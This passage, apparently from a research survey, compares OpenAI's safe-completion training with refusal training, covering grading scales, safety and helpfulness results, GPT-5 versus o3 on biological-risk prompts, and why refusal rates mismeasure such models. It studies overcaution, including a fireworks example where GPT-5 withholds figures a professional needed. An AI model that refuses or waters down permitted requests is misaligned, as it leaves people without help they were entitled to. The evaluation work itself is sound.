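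The graders scored helpfulness from 1 to 4 and counted it only for safe answers. A bare refusal scored 1, safety advice 2, a partial answer or useful alternative 3, and a full answer 4. The table compares safe completions with refusal training.

| Type of request | Safety | Helpfulness of safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher |
| Dual-use | Better | Slightly higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than one point higher |

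As expected, safe completions improved safety on requests with an unclear purpose. The largest gain in helpfulness was on malicious requests, but the model didn't necessarily comply with them more often, because replacing a bare refusal with one that offers safety advice is enough to raise the helpfulness score from 1 to 2. The grader also rewards the same kind of indirect help that the training rewarded, so some gain was almost guaranteed.

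The one regression was on malicious requests about illegal activity, where the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor, because the model's unsafe answers were less severe overall.

As a partly independent check, three to five people who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time. Yuan and colleagues report that the average score on a safety scale from 0 to 3 was 2.57 for safe completions and 2.51 for refusal training, a small but statistically significant difference. Safe completions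 also cut the share of clearly unsafe answers by a third.

GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, improved on o3 by larger margins, scoring nine points higher for safety on dual-use requests and ten points higher on malicious ones. On 620 prompts about biological risk, 14.7% of its unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% for o3. But GPT-5 is also a newer, more capable model with different training data, so these gains can't all come from safe completions. In the controlled pair, safety on the biology prompts didn't change, and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

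Both comparisons show that one kind of safety tuning can work better than another. Neither includes a model without safety tuning, so they don't show how much either kind improves on an untuned model.

### Why refusal rates describe these models less well

Some safe completions are neither refusals nor harmful answers. In a hypothetical example, a refusal-trained model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and gives dangerous answers to the other 20. A safe-completion model refuses 50, gives a safe overview for 40 and gives dangerous answers to 10. The second model gives half as many dangerous answers, yet its H is 50% instead of 80%. Beam's test would pass only its 50 refusals, while OpenAI's grading would also pass the 40 safe overviews, for a total of 90.

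The benign refusal rate can mislead in the opposite direction. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 declined to give any figures but offered a checklist of questions for suppliers and advice to consult the relevant standards. Other models might give a similarly limited answer without explicitly declining, and many judges would count that as compliance. B would then fall even though a professional who needed the figures still wouldn't have them.

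Safety scores alone are no better. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a short public summary of the research, acknowledges that a model can be safe by refusing everything. A fair test of a model trained this way must measure at least how often its answers to harmful requests contain something dangerous and how fully it answers harmless ones. Yuan and colleagues measured both, but published most scores only as charts and gave no separate false-refusal rate.

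Outside tests suggest that GPT-5 still handles openly harmful requests well. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected scores from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard. GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1 on HarmBench, compared with 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.40 for Grok 4. On XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts combined, all four scored between 0.96 and 0.99, a range too narrow to distinguish them clearly. AIMS now lists HarmBench as saturated, and neither test has many of the ambiguous requests that OpenAI designed safe completions to handle.

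*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes making refusals more constructive by adding an explanation and safer alternatives, without changing which requests the model refuses. H would still be meaningful for such a model if the judge classifies these more helpful responses as refusals.
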